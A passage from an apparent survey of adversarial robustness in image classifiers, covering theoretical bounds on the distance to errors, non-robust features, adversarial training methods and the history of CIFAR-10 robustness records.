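$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2$$

with 1, where the zᵢ are the point's coordinates and the αᵢ are learned. The squared coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer one, so the network is perfect exactly when every αᵢ lies between 1/1.69, or 0.59, and 1. With fresh data throughout training, it learned such a solution. With a training set of one million points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were outside the range. (The paper gives 325 of the 500 in one place and 394 in another, with estimated error rates of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹.)

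At a random point on the inner sphere, each squared coordinate is around 1/500. The sum is therefore close to the average of the coefficients, and those that are too high cancel those that are too low. An attacker undoes the cancellation by moving the point towards an axis with a coefficient above 1. Where the sphere meets an axis with a coefficient of 1.2, the sum is 1.2 and the network gives the wrong answer. Random sampling practically never produces such a point.

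Ordinary training doesn't correct this. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect set of coefficients and continued training, the average loss fell while the worst-case loss rose, and the attack could find errors again after 1,000 steps. The training loss falls as the network becomes more confident on typical points, and letting some coefficients drift out of range can increase that confidence.

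### The theorem and its proof

Let E be the set of points on the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, and d(E) the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest point of E. If the classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere is p, and p is at least one half, then

$$d(E) \le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution falls, for example 2.33 when p is 0.99. The O allows for a constant factor, which was close to 1 in simulations. The bound does not depend on the classifier's design.

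The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality of 1977, which shows that a fixed amount of error is farthest from the rest of the sphere when it is all gathered in one round cap at a pole. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) states the same fact in terms of neighbourhoods, saying that the cap has the smallest neighbourhood of all sets of a given size. Any real classifier's errors are therefore at least as close, on average, to other points on the sphere as those of a cap of the same size.

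To find where the cap begins, let x₁ be a point's height along the axis through the pole. The squares of a point's n coordinates sum to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√n in size, and for large n the height is close to normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√n. A cap holding a share 1 − p of the surface therefore starts at a height of about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. The average point has a height near zero, so it is about that far from the cap.

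On an ordinary globe, a cap covering 1% of the surface extends about 11 degrees from the pole. In 500 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the sphere starts at a height of 2.33/√500, or about 0.10 of the radius, which is only 6 degrees from the equator. Nearly all of the surface also lies close to the equator, so almost every point on the sphere is close to the cap.

Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, express it with the function

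$$\alpha(\varepsilon) = \sup\{\,1-\mu(A_\varepsilon) : \mu(A)\ge \tfrac12\,\}$$

where μ(A) is the share of the data in a set A, and A_ε is A together with everything within ε of it. The function gives the largest share of the data that can be further than ε from a set containing at least half of it. On high-dimensional spheres it shrinks exponentially as ε grows.

Under the bound, a classifier in 500 dimensions would have to cut its error rate from one in a hundred to about one in 600,000 to raise the average distance to the nearest error from 0.10 to 0.21. Gilmer and colleagues compared the bound with 60 trained networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the largest possible for that rate. The main network, which had no observed errors, did somewhat worse. If one point in ten million were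 an error, errors arranged in a cap would be 0.23 away, compared with the 0.18 that the attack found.

The theorem does not constrain an optimal classifier, which has no errors on the spheres, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the result as covering even that case. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a classifier that is nearly perfect and robust. It links any two data points that are closer than a threshold slightly above √2. Points on the inner sphere are then nearly all linked to one another, while points on the outer sphere, typically 1.84 apart, have no links. Moving a point slightly does not change its group.

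### From spheres to noisy photographs

The distribution of photographs is unknown, so Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, fixed one photograph and studied noisy copies of it. They made each copy by adding noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, to each of the photograph's n values. When n is large, nearly all the copies lie at a distance of about σ√n from the photograph, so they approximately form a sphere around it.

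Suppose that the boundary between the right label and the wrong ones is flat. Only the part of the noise at right angles to the boundary can carry a copy across. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of pixels. If the classifier mislabels a share μ of the copies, with μ below one half, the distance from the clean photograph to the nearest error is

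$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance to the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. The noise has a norm of about 5.5 on CIFAR-10 and 39 on an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. A typical noisy copy is therefore about 24 times farther away than the nearest error on CIFAR-10 and about 170 times farther on ImageNet. This factor grows with √n, as it did for the linear classifier worked through by hand. If a network's boundary is flat and it misclassifies 1% of noisy images, it must also fail on a change far too small to see.

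A neural network's boundaries are never exactly flat, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality does not require them to be. It implies that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), with equality when the boundary is flat. An attacker usually starts from the clean photograph instead, and for that distance the formula is only an estimate that depends on the boundary being roughly flat. Both the bound and the estimate assume that the noise leaves the true label unchanged.

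Ford and colleagues tested the estimate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then compared the predicted distance to the nearest error with the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. For most pictures, the two distances were close. For one photograph of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error was 0.246 away, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found a different wrong label only 0.024 away, so the formula is a rough guide for any single picture.

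The formula fits less well for networks that have had adversarial training, which means training on attacked pictures. On CIFAR-10, this training reduced errors in noise, but it moved errors further away than the formula predicted. On MNIST, it made a network more robust to small perturbations without improving its accuracy in noise, which Ford and colleagues attributed to a boundary that is far from flat.

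For ordinary networks, the relation suggests that measuring accuracy in Gaussian noise is a quick check on a proposed defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that later attacks had broken, and none had improved this accuracy. But removing errors in noise is hard. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy pictures at σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training set but only 77.5% on noisy test pictures. Conversely, randomized smoothing, a later method, uses a low error rate in noise to prove that no error is nearby.

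### Real classes are not spheres

The spheres theorem carries over to clean photographs only if their distribution is similarly spread out, so that every set of noticeable size is close to most of the data. Gilmer and colleagues found a counterexample in handwritten digits. Points on a sphere vary equally in all directions, but about a hundred directions account for most of the variation in MNIST's 784 pixel values. They made a flat cut across the direction with the most variation, with 1% of the digits beyond it. The average distance from a test digit to the set beyond the cut was 6.59.

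If a classifier's errors were arranged like that, it would be very robust despite its 1% error rate. An ordinary convolutional network got 0.7% of clean digits wrong, and its nearest known errors were 1.3 away on average. An adversarially trained network got twice as many wrong, 1.4%, but its nearest known errors were 5.0 away on average. The true distances may be shorter, since attacks can miss the nearest error. Still, the ordinary network's errors are much closer than its error rate requires.

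Tanay, Andrews and Griffin deliberately widened this gap in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018). They took a network that read photographed house numbers with 92.0% accuracy and altered its first layer to respond strongly to patterns that hardly vary in real pictures. Since real pictures barely contain these patterns, the accuracy did not change. The median size of a successful perturbation fell by a factor of 22, from 1.5 to 0.067. On real data, test error alone does not determine how far inputs are from the nearest errors.

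Larger images might still behave more like spheres. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues examined this by shrinking high-resolution pictures to a series of smaller sizes, so that the dimension changed while the content stayed the same. The classes became *more* localized as resolution rose: the region that holds most of a class took up an exponentially shrinking part of the space of possible images. This undermines an earlier theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, which puts the chance that an input is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, at no less than

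$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere. As a class crowds into a smaller region, U grows exponentially and the guarantee can drop below zero, where it is worthless.

Attacks nevertheless became easier as resolution rose, on every kind of network tested. The theorems thus seem to predict the right trend even though real images don't meet their conditions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is how the data lie in a high-dimensional space or how the networks are designed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also says that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

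### Predictive patterns that people do not see

If an ordinary network's errors are closer than they have to be, something in its training must cause this. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute these errors to patterns that do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, and the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that it tends to indicate the right label. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation within the budget for each picture. A faint texture would be useful but not robust if it appeared mostly in cat photographs and an invisible change could erase or add it. Training a network for accuracy does not favor ears over such a texture.

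They tested this by relabelling attacked pictures:

1. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and choose a different label at random, say "cat".
2. Compute a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network call the picture a cat.
3. Store the altered picture with the label "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Repeat this for the whole training set and train a new network from scratch on the result.
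5. Test the new network on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

If perturbations merely exploited quirks of the first network, the new one would learn almost nothing of use, because the visible content of its training pictures has no connection with their labels. In a stricter version, the new label always depended on the old one, so that every dog became a cat, for example. A network that learned from the visible dogs would then call real dogs cats and do worse than chance. These are the accuracies on unmodified test pictures:

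| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new label at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. In the random version, a perturbation can slightly strengthen visible features of the new class, and Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis showing that this could account for a little of the accuracy. The stricter version is better evidence because its visible features point to the wrong answer. A network that scores 43.7% despite them must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for real pictures.

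This account also explains transfer. Two networks trained on similar data pick up the same brittle patterns, so a perturbation that alters those patterns fools both. Among five network designs, the original perturbations most often fooled the ones that learned most from the relabelled pictures.

It is less clear what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small fragments of things people do see, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless artefacts of the dataset. Some adversarial examples may involve no such pattern, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) calls these cases adversarial bugs.

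Crawford and colleagues designed perturbations that fool one network but not copies of it trained from other random starting points. They then flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the perturbed pictures slightly, as in ordinary training. After these changes, the network still gave the attacker's label to 95% of pictures from a standard PGD attack, but to only 4% of the non-transferring pictures. It gave 86% of the non-transferring pictures their true label again. When only small perturbations were allowed, a sizable share of successful attacks on an undefended network were bugs, but most used predictive patterns when larger perturbations were allowed.

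The companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues has held up less well. They built a training set meant to keep only the patterns an adversarially trained network uses, and reported that ordinary training on it gave good robust accuracy. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the filtered pictures still contained non-robust features.

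### How much of image space a network accepts

Both the spheres and the relabelling experiment begin with the data. In their March preprint *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) instead studied every possible image that a network confidently assigns to a class, whether or not it looks like anything. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. For CIFAR-10, it contains every image that the network assigns to the class with a probability above 90%.

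To sample the set, they started from an image of pure random noise and changed it by gradient ascent until the network was confident enough. They repeated this up to a million times and measured how many directions the resulting images varied in. One of their two measures is the participation ratio,

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal direction. Images that vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others have a participation ratio of k.

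Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class had a ratio of about 10. The images that an undefended network confidently put in that class had a ratio of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. On ImageNet the figures were about 20 and more than 130,000, out of 150,528. Salvatore and colleagues argue that if a class fills nearly every dimension, any picture must be close to it, so an attacker needs to change the picture only slightly.

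They predicted that more robust networks would accept a lower-dimensional set, and checked this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The dimension, measured by participation ratio, fell as robust accuracy rose, but it was still about 250 for the most robust networks, some 25 times that of photographs. In one of these, with 71% robust accuracy, a few classes had ratios of only 80 to 140, and the images sampled from them were recognizable as a deer, a dog or a horse. For less robust networks, nearly all samples looked like noise.

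The correlation is weaker evidence for the cause than it seems, because the sampling method links the two quantities. Every sample starts as noise, and pure noise already has a participation ratio close to 3,072. The less a sample has to change before the network becomes confident, the closer it stays to pure noise and the higher the measured dimension. That dimension may therefore partly reflect how easily gradient steps can change the network's output, which is close to what robust accuracy measures. The ratio for photographs comes from real pictures, not from a search that began in noise, so the two ratios aren't strictly comparable.

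Salvatore and colleagues also support the link by modelling a class as a d-dimensional ellipsoid in D-dimensional space. They calculate that the expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly (D − d)/6, plus a term for any part of the distance that the ellipsoid's width doesn't cover. For CIFAR-10, they estimate that the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional class to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. But a squared distance of 50 is an L2 norm of about 7, roughly twenty times the 0.33 that Carlini and Wagner needed. The model predicts the direction of the effect correctly but doesn't explain why the perturbations are so small.

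### Where the accounts conflict

The theorems for spheres and noise assume that a classifier makes some errors, and describe how close those errors must be to randomly drawn inputs. Ilyas and colleagues offer a reason why training leaves errors so close to them. The linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues accounts for the nearly flat boundary that the noise formula requires.

The main disagreement is about accuracy. On the spheres, a classifier can push errors substantially further away only by making fewer of them. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, part of a network's accuracy comes from brittle patterns, and a network that gives them up becomes more robust and less accurate. Clean accuracy on real images favours the second view, as with the adversarially trained MNIST network and the two CIFAR-100 classifiers from RobustBench. Ford and colleagues can accept those cases because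 they count errors on noisy images instead of clean ones, and on CIFAR-10 adversarial training reduced errors in noise even as it lowered clean accuracy.

Salvatore and colleagues object that brittle patterns cannot explain why a robust network's whole set of accepted images shrinks in dimension. The two accounts may still be compatible, since noise would have to be changed much more before a network insensitive to faint patterns classified it as a cat. Salvatore and colleagues disagree more sharply with the concentration theorems, which explain the errors by the dimension of the data or of the image space. No training method can alter that dimension, but adversarial training already changes the property of the trained network that Salvatore and colleagues blame.

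## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10

Adversarial training is the defence behind every leading score on CIFAR-10. The network learns from attacked pictures instead of ordinary ones, and the trainer recomputes the attack as the network changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* derived the method from the robust risk, by looking for the parameters θ that make it as small as possible:

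$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. One training step handles them in that order:

1. Draw a batch of training pictures with their labels.
2. Perturb each picture by running PGD against the current parameters. The 2017 paper took seven steps of 2 levels each, with a budget of 8 levels out of 255.
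3. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, using their original labels, and its gradient with respect to the parameters. The perturbations stay fixed during this calculation.
4. Change the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

When the same picture comes up again, the trainer discards the old perturbation and computes a new one.

The third step holds δ fixed when computing the gradient, even though the worst perturbation changes whenever the parameters do. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, justifies this for smooth functions. At the exact worst perturbation, the loss is already as high as the budget allows, so a slight shift in δ makes almost no difference, and the gradient with δ held fixed still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because neural networks aren't smooth everywhere and PGD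 only approximates the maximum. The paper relied instead on its experiments, in which the loss on attacked training pictures fell steadily.

The attack used in training has to be strong. Networks trained at this budget on fast gradient sign perturbations learned to handle only that narrow set of patterns and were not robust to PGD. The network also has to be large, because its decision boundary must avoid a whole box around each picture and not just a point. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave every picture the same label when trained against PGD. The CIFAR-10 network was therefore a residual network (ResNet), a common design for image classifiers, with layers ten times as wide as usual.

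That network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained version classified 56.1% of test pictures correctly under the fast gradient sign method and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Perturbations transferred from an ordinary network lowered its accuracy only to 86.0%, but those from a second adversarially trained copy lowered it to 64.2%. An attacker without access to an adversarially trained network can therefore do much more damage by training a surrogate the same way.

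### The cost of a step, and a shortcut that can collapse

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measure training compute in forward passes, where one pass is the work of running a picture through the network once. An ordinary training step takes about three, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass that updates the parameters. A PGD step takes only two because it needs the gradient for the pixels alone. In the recipe they describe as common practice, ten PGD steps take 20 passes, computing the answer on the clean picture takes one more, and the final update takes six, for a total of 27, or nine times the compute of an ordinary step. By the same count, the original seven-step version takes 17 passes, a little under six times the compute of an ordinary step.

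A one-step attack would remove most of this computation, and researchers have tried to make it work by adding random noise before the step or changing the norm that defines it. But one-step training can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy suddenly drops to almost nothing. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four one-step methods on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 4/255, all four gave a robust accuracy above 54%. At 12/255, two of them scored 0.00%, and the other two about 30% and 32%. Clean accuracy stays high throughout the collapse, so someone monitoring only clean accuracy would not notice it.

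### TRADES: setting the price of robustness

The original objective trains on attacked pictures only and gives the trainer no direct control over how much clean accuracy to give up. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues proposed a loss with such a control, called TRADES. They began by splitting the errors that count against robust accuracy into two kinds. Some pictures the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Others it gets right, but an attacker can push them across a nearby boundary. A classifier with 94% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy has 6% of the first kind and 44% of the second. TRADES gives each kind its own term:

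$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

Here f returns a probability for each label, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. The second penalizes the largest change in the network's output that an attack can cause. It doesn't use the true label, so a misclassified picture adds nothing to it if no attack changes the output.

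The trainer chooses β, and a higher value puts more weight on stable answers and less on correct ones. Bartoldson and colleagues use β = 5. Most of the recent leading networks were trained with recipes built on this loss.

### Robust overfitting and the demand for more pictures

An adversarially trained network can lose robustness if training continues too long. After a certain point, the training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy holds steady, but robust accuracy on test images declines. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it happens gradually and occurs even when training uses strong multi-step attacks. The network fits the regions around its training images in ways that don't carry over to new images. Stopping training when robust accuracy on held-out images peaks can limit the damage.

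More pictures help further, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 for training. Trainers can add photographs from outside the dataset or generate pictures with a diffusion model, a network that starts from noise and removes it in stages. They fit the model to the same 50,000 pictures and use it to produce millions of new labelled ones. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call this arguably the most effective remedy so far. The generated pictures help even though the diffusion model is trained only on photographs that are also available for training the classifier. The usual explanation is the quality of the generated pictures, but Huang and colleagues doubt that this is the most essential factor. They point to earlier evidence that generated pictures are easier to classify than real ones.

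Huang and colleagues also tried a second use of the diffusion model. While it removes noise from a picture, its inner layers compute a description of what the picture contains. The researchers fed a slightly noisy version of each training picture to a frozen diffusion model. They then trained the classifier so that its inner description of the *attacked* picture, after passing through a small extra network, pointed in the same direction as the diffusion model's. The diffusion model isn't needed after training, so the classifier runs as fast as before. The table gives clean and robust accuracy at 8/255, first for adversarial training alone and then with this addition. WRN stands for Wide ResNet, and the numbers after it are the depth and width factor. ViT stands for vision transformer.

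| Generated pictures | Network | Clean | Robust | Clean, with addition | Robust, with addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | WRN-34-10 | 84.62% | 55.27% | 89.18% | 57.71% |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 91.12% | 63.35% | 92.32% | 64.09% |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% | 93.17% | 67.86% |
| 20 million | ViT-B/2 | 92.21% | 66.41% | 93.26% | 67.68% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 94.35% | 71.31% | 95.13% | 72.03% |

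Robust accuracy is eight points higher with the first million generated pictures, even though the network is slightly shallower. Some of this gain may come from longer training, which increased from 200 passes through the data to 400. Going from 1 million to 20 million pictures adds about four more points, but the training is also six times as long. When Wang and colleagues, who developed this recipe, doubled the training time on the same million pictures, robust accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, so most of the four points probably came from the additional pictures.

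The diffusion model's internal representations raise robust accuracy by 2.4 points without generated images and by 0.6 to 1.3 points with them. To test whether training on noisy images was enough to produce this gain, Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images. With a million generated images, robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, lower than with no added representations, which suggests that learning to generate images matters.

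### From 45.8% to 75.28%

RobustBench has tracked these scores since 2020. It lists each entry's AutoAttack score and the lowest accuracy that any other attack has reached. To keep a standard test meaningful, it excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimization loop on each input. According to *RobustBench*, these features mostly hinder standard attacks without making the classifier much more robust.

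The table shows the main advances at 8/255. The first score is somewhat inflated because it comes from 20 steps of PGD, while the others come from the stronger AutoAttack, in a few cases combined with further attacks.

| Year | Training pictures added to CIFAR-10 | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | none | wide ResNet | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| 2021 | 1 million generated | WRN-106-16 | 88.50% | 64.58% |
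| 2021 | outside photographs | WRN-70-16 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated | WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated | WRN-70-16, redesigned | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated | WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2024 | the same, with MeanSparse | WRN-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

Changes in architecture alone contributed little. The redesigned network of 2023 gained 0.38 points over a standard one trained on the same data. Larger networks helped, but earlier teams had used size inefficiently. The 70.69% network has 267 million parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% with 79 million parameters and the same training compute by training on more images. They set their record of 73.71% with a network of 366 million parameters and 500 million training samples, including repeats.

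The last step in the table involves no training. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds a filter to the finished 73.71% network before each activation function, the simple nonlinear operation that follows each layer. The filter uses the mean and standard deviation, measured over the training set, of each channel, a set of values that respond to the same pattern across the picture. It replaces any value within a chosen number of standard deviations of the mean with the mean itself and leaves the rest alone. The reasoning is that small variations around the mean are so common that they carry little information about the picture's class, but an attacker can exploit them.

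That gain of 1.57 points deserves more caution than the earlier ones. Inside the filtered band the output is constant and the gradient is zero, which is why Amini and colleagues don't train with the filter in place. The zero gradient could also hinder gradient attacks without removing the errors those attacks are meant to find. AutoAttack includes one attack that needs no gradients, but a stricter test would replace the filter with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

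The scores just below the record seem reliable against known attacks. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) ran a new attack and then 16 others in sequence on several RobustBench networks. The accuracy of one leading network was 71.10% under AutoAttack and 71.00% under this sequence. The accuracy of a classifier that mixes two networks fell further, from 68.06% to 67.07%, so scores for unusual designs are still less certain.

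The record seems to have stood for two years. In *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 survey of the leaderboard, Bunzel (2026) still lists the MeanSparse network first and notes that no entry is newer than 2024. Huang and colleagues' best result in 2026, 72.03%, is more than three points lower. Under attack, the leading network still fails on about one random picture in four, so an attacker who could choose the picture would need about four tries to find one it fails on.

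### A formula for the ceiling

If more data and larger networks raised robust accuracy this far, perhaps they could finish the job. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training more than 200 combinations of network and dataset, with 6 million to 316 million parameters and 5 million to 100 million generated pictures. They also varied the quality of the pictures, measured by the Fréchet inception distance or FID, which is zero when generated pictures match real ones statistically. Their best generator had an FID of 1.65. The loss on attacked test pictures followed

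$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. A second fit converts the loss to robust accuracy, as 1.2575 − 0.7496 L.

For the record network, N is 366 million and D is 500 million. At an FID of 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, and the predicted accuracy is about 74%, close to the measured 73.71%. Neither a larger network nor more pictures of the same quality can reduce the third term, which makes up four fifths of the loss. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many pictures.

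With unlimited parameters and pictures, only the third term is left. At an FID of 1.65, it corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%. The ceiling near 90% that the paper is known for also assumes a perfect generator, with an FID of zero. The loss is then 0.48 and the accuracy 89.8%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to this accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

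The ceiling is extrapolated well beyond the data, and its height depends on the formula chosen. An alternative fitted to the same experiments has a final term of 0.52, which corresponds to a ceiling of 87%. These accuracies also come from a PGD test that gives scores about one point higher than AutoAttack. More importantly, the formula describes one training recipe. MeanSparse added 1.57 points with almost no extra compute. If that gain is real, a change of method can achieve what the formula predicts would require many times the record network's compute.

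Scale without adversarial training has a weaker effect. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 ImageNet classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. The attacks changed the test pictures visibly, with methods such as geometric masks, blur and artistic styles. Ten times as much training data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2 percentage points on average, though some of that may be due to model size, since the classifiers trained on more data also tended to be larger. These attacks don't search for the worst perturbation within a budget, so the figures can't be compared with those for CIFAR-10.

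### Pictures within the budget that mislead people

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the method is limited or that the test is impossible to pass. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test pictures that their record network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled each attacked picture and rated their confidence. The three people then labelled the clean versions. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set.

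In 39% of the invalid cases, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. For example, a horse had taken on the features of a dog, though no pixel value had changed by more than eight levels out of 255. The other invalid pictures didn't clearly show anything. When a network has been trained to ignore the faint patterns that fool ordinary networks, an attacker can do little except change what the picture seems to show. The attacks used in training can also do this, so adversarial training sometimes teaches the network to call a picture a horse when people would call it a dog.

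Bartoldson and colleagues put average human accuracy at 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling, by assuming that people would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly. The match may be partly luck, because the study had three volunteers, all from the team, and the human figure depends on which network the attack targeted. The reported averages also imply that the volunteers mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions, so some of their errors came from CIFAR-10's tiny, unclear pictures rather than the attack. But the main finding doesn't depend on the match. Human accuracy was about 25 points lower on the attacked versions than on the clean ones, so a perturbation of 8/255 can change what people see, and no classifier that agrees with people could score 100%.

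Without the invalid pictures, the record network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and the average human's 96.46%. A smaller perturbation budget would also avoid the problem. The vision transformer that Huang and colleagues trained with diffusion descriptions has a robust accuracy of 72.03% at 8/255 and 91.74% at 2/255.

### The accuracy that robust networks lose

Papers on adversarial training usually report clean accuracy next to robust accuracy but omit an ordinary network's score. Bunzel added this baseline for all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench tables. The table below gives the models' average shortfall in clean accuracy, in percentage points. The first comparison is with the best ordinary classifier listed for the dataset. The second is with an ordinary network of the same architecture or, if it had no published figure, a related one. The third includes only the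 same-architecture comparisons.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Best ordinary model | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The first comparison measures how much accuracy someone would lose by choosing a robust network over the best one available. It overstates the effect of adversarial training because the best ordinary classifiers also have better architectures. The matched comparisons come closer to isolating that effect, and they show a loss of between seven and eight points on CIFAR-10. This agrees with the original experiment, where the same network lost 7.9 points.

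These averages include old models. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust models have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinary model's 99.5%. The matching is also rough, because 94 of the 184 matches use a related architecture and the baselines come from papers with different training recipes. Many robust networks were trained on millions of generated pictures, while the ordinary networks were not. If those pictures would also improve ordinary networks, the matched figures understate the accuracy lost to adversarial training. The case of the 2018 critique covers when robustness is worth the lost accuracy.

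### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Some researchers argue that no method could avoid this loss. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues made the best-known case in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), using an artificial two-class problem. One feature agrees with the true label 95% of the time and is too large for the attacker to reverse. Many other features each lean towards the true label by a tiny amount η, hidden in much larger noise. A classifier that averages enough of these weak features is almost always right, but an attacker who can change every feature by 2η can make them all lean the other way by the same amount. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, against this attacker, a classifier with an error rate of δ on clean inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so one with 99% clean accuracy can't exceed 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature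 has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

The proof is sound, but it applies only to problems built like this one. Its conclusion fails for the two spheres, where a classifier that measures the distance to the centre is perfectly accurate and also robust to any change smaller than half the gap between them. It is not known whether CIFAR-10 is more like the problem in the proof or the two spheres. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that ordinary networks use weak, fragile features like those in the proof, but it doesn't show that a classifier needs them to be accurate.

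For a fixed network and dataset, every measurement suggests a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. In the comparison of one-step methods, the most robust method's clean accuracy fell from 89.0% at a training budget of 2/255 to 79.8% at 8/255 and 58.4% at 16/255. Over the years, however, clean and robust accuracy have risen together, from 87.3% and 45.8% to 93.6% and 75.28%. More data and the diffusion descriptions each improved both. The transformer trained with these descriptions reached 95.13% clean accuracy, almost the same as the 95.2% that the wide ResNet of 2017 reached with ordinary training.

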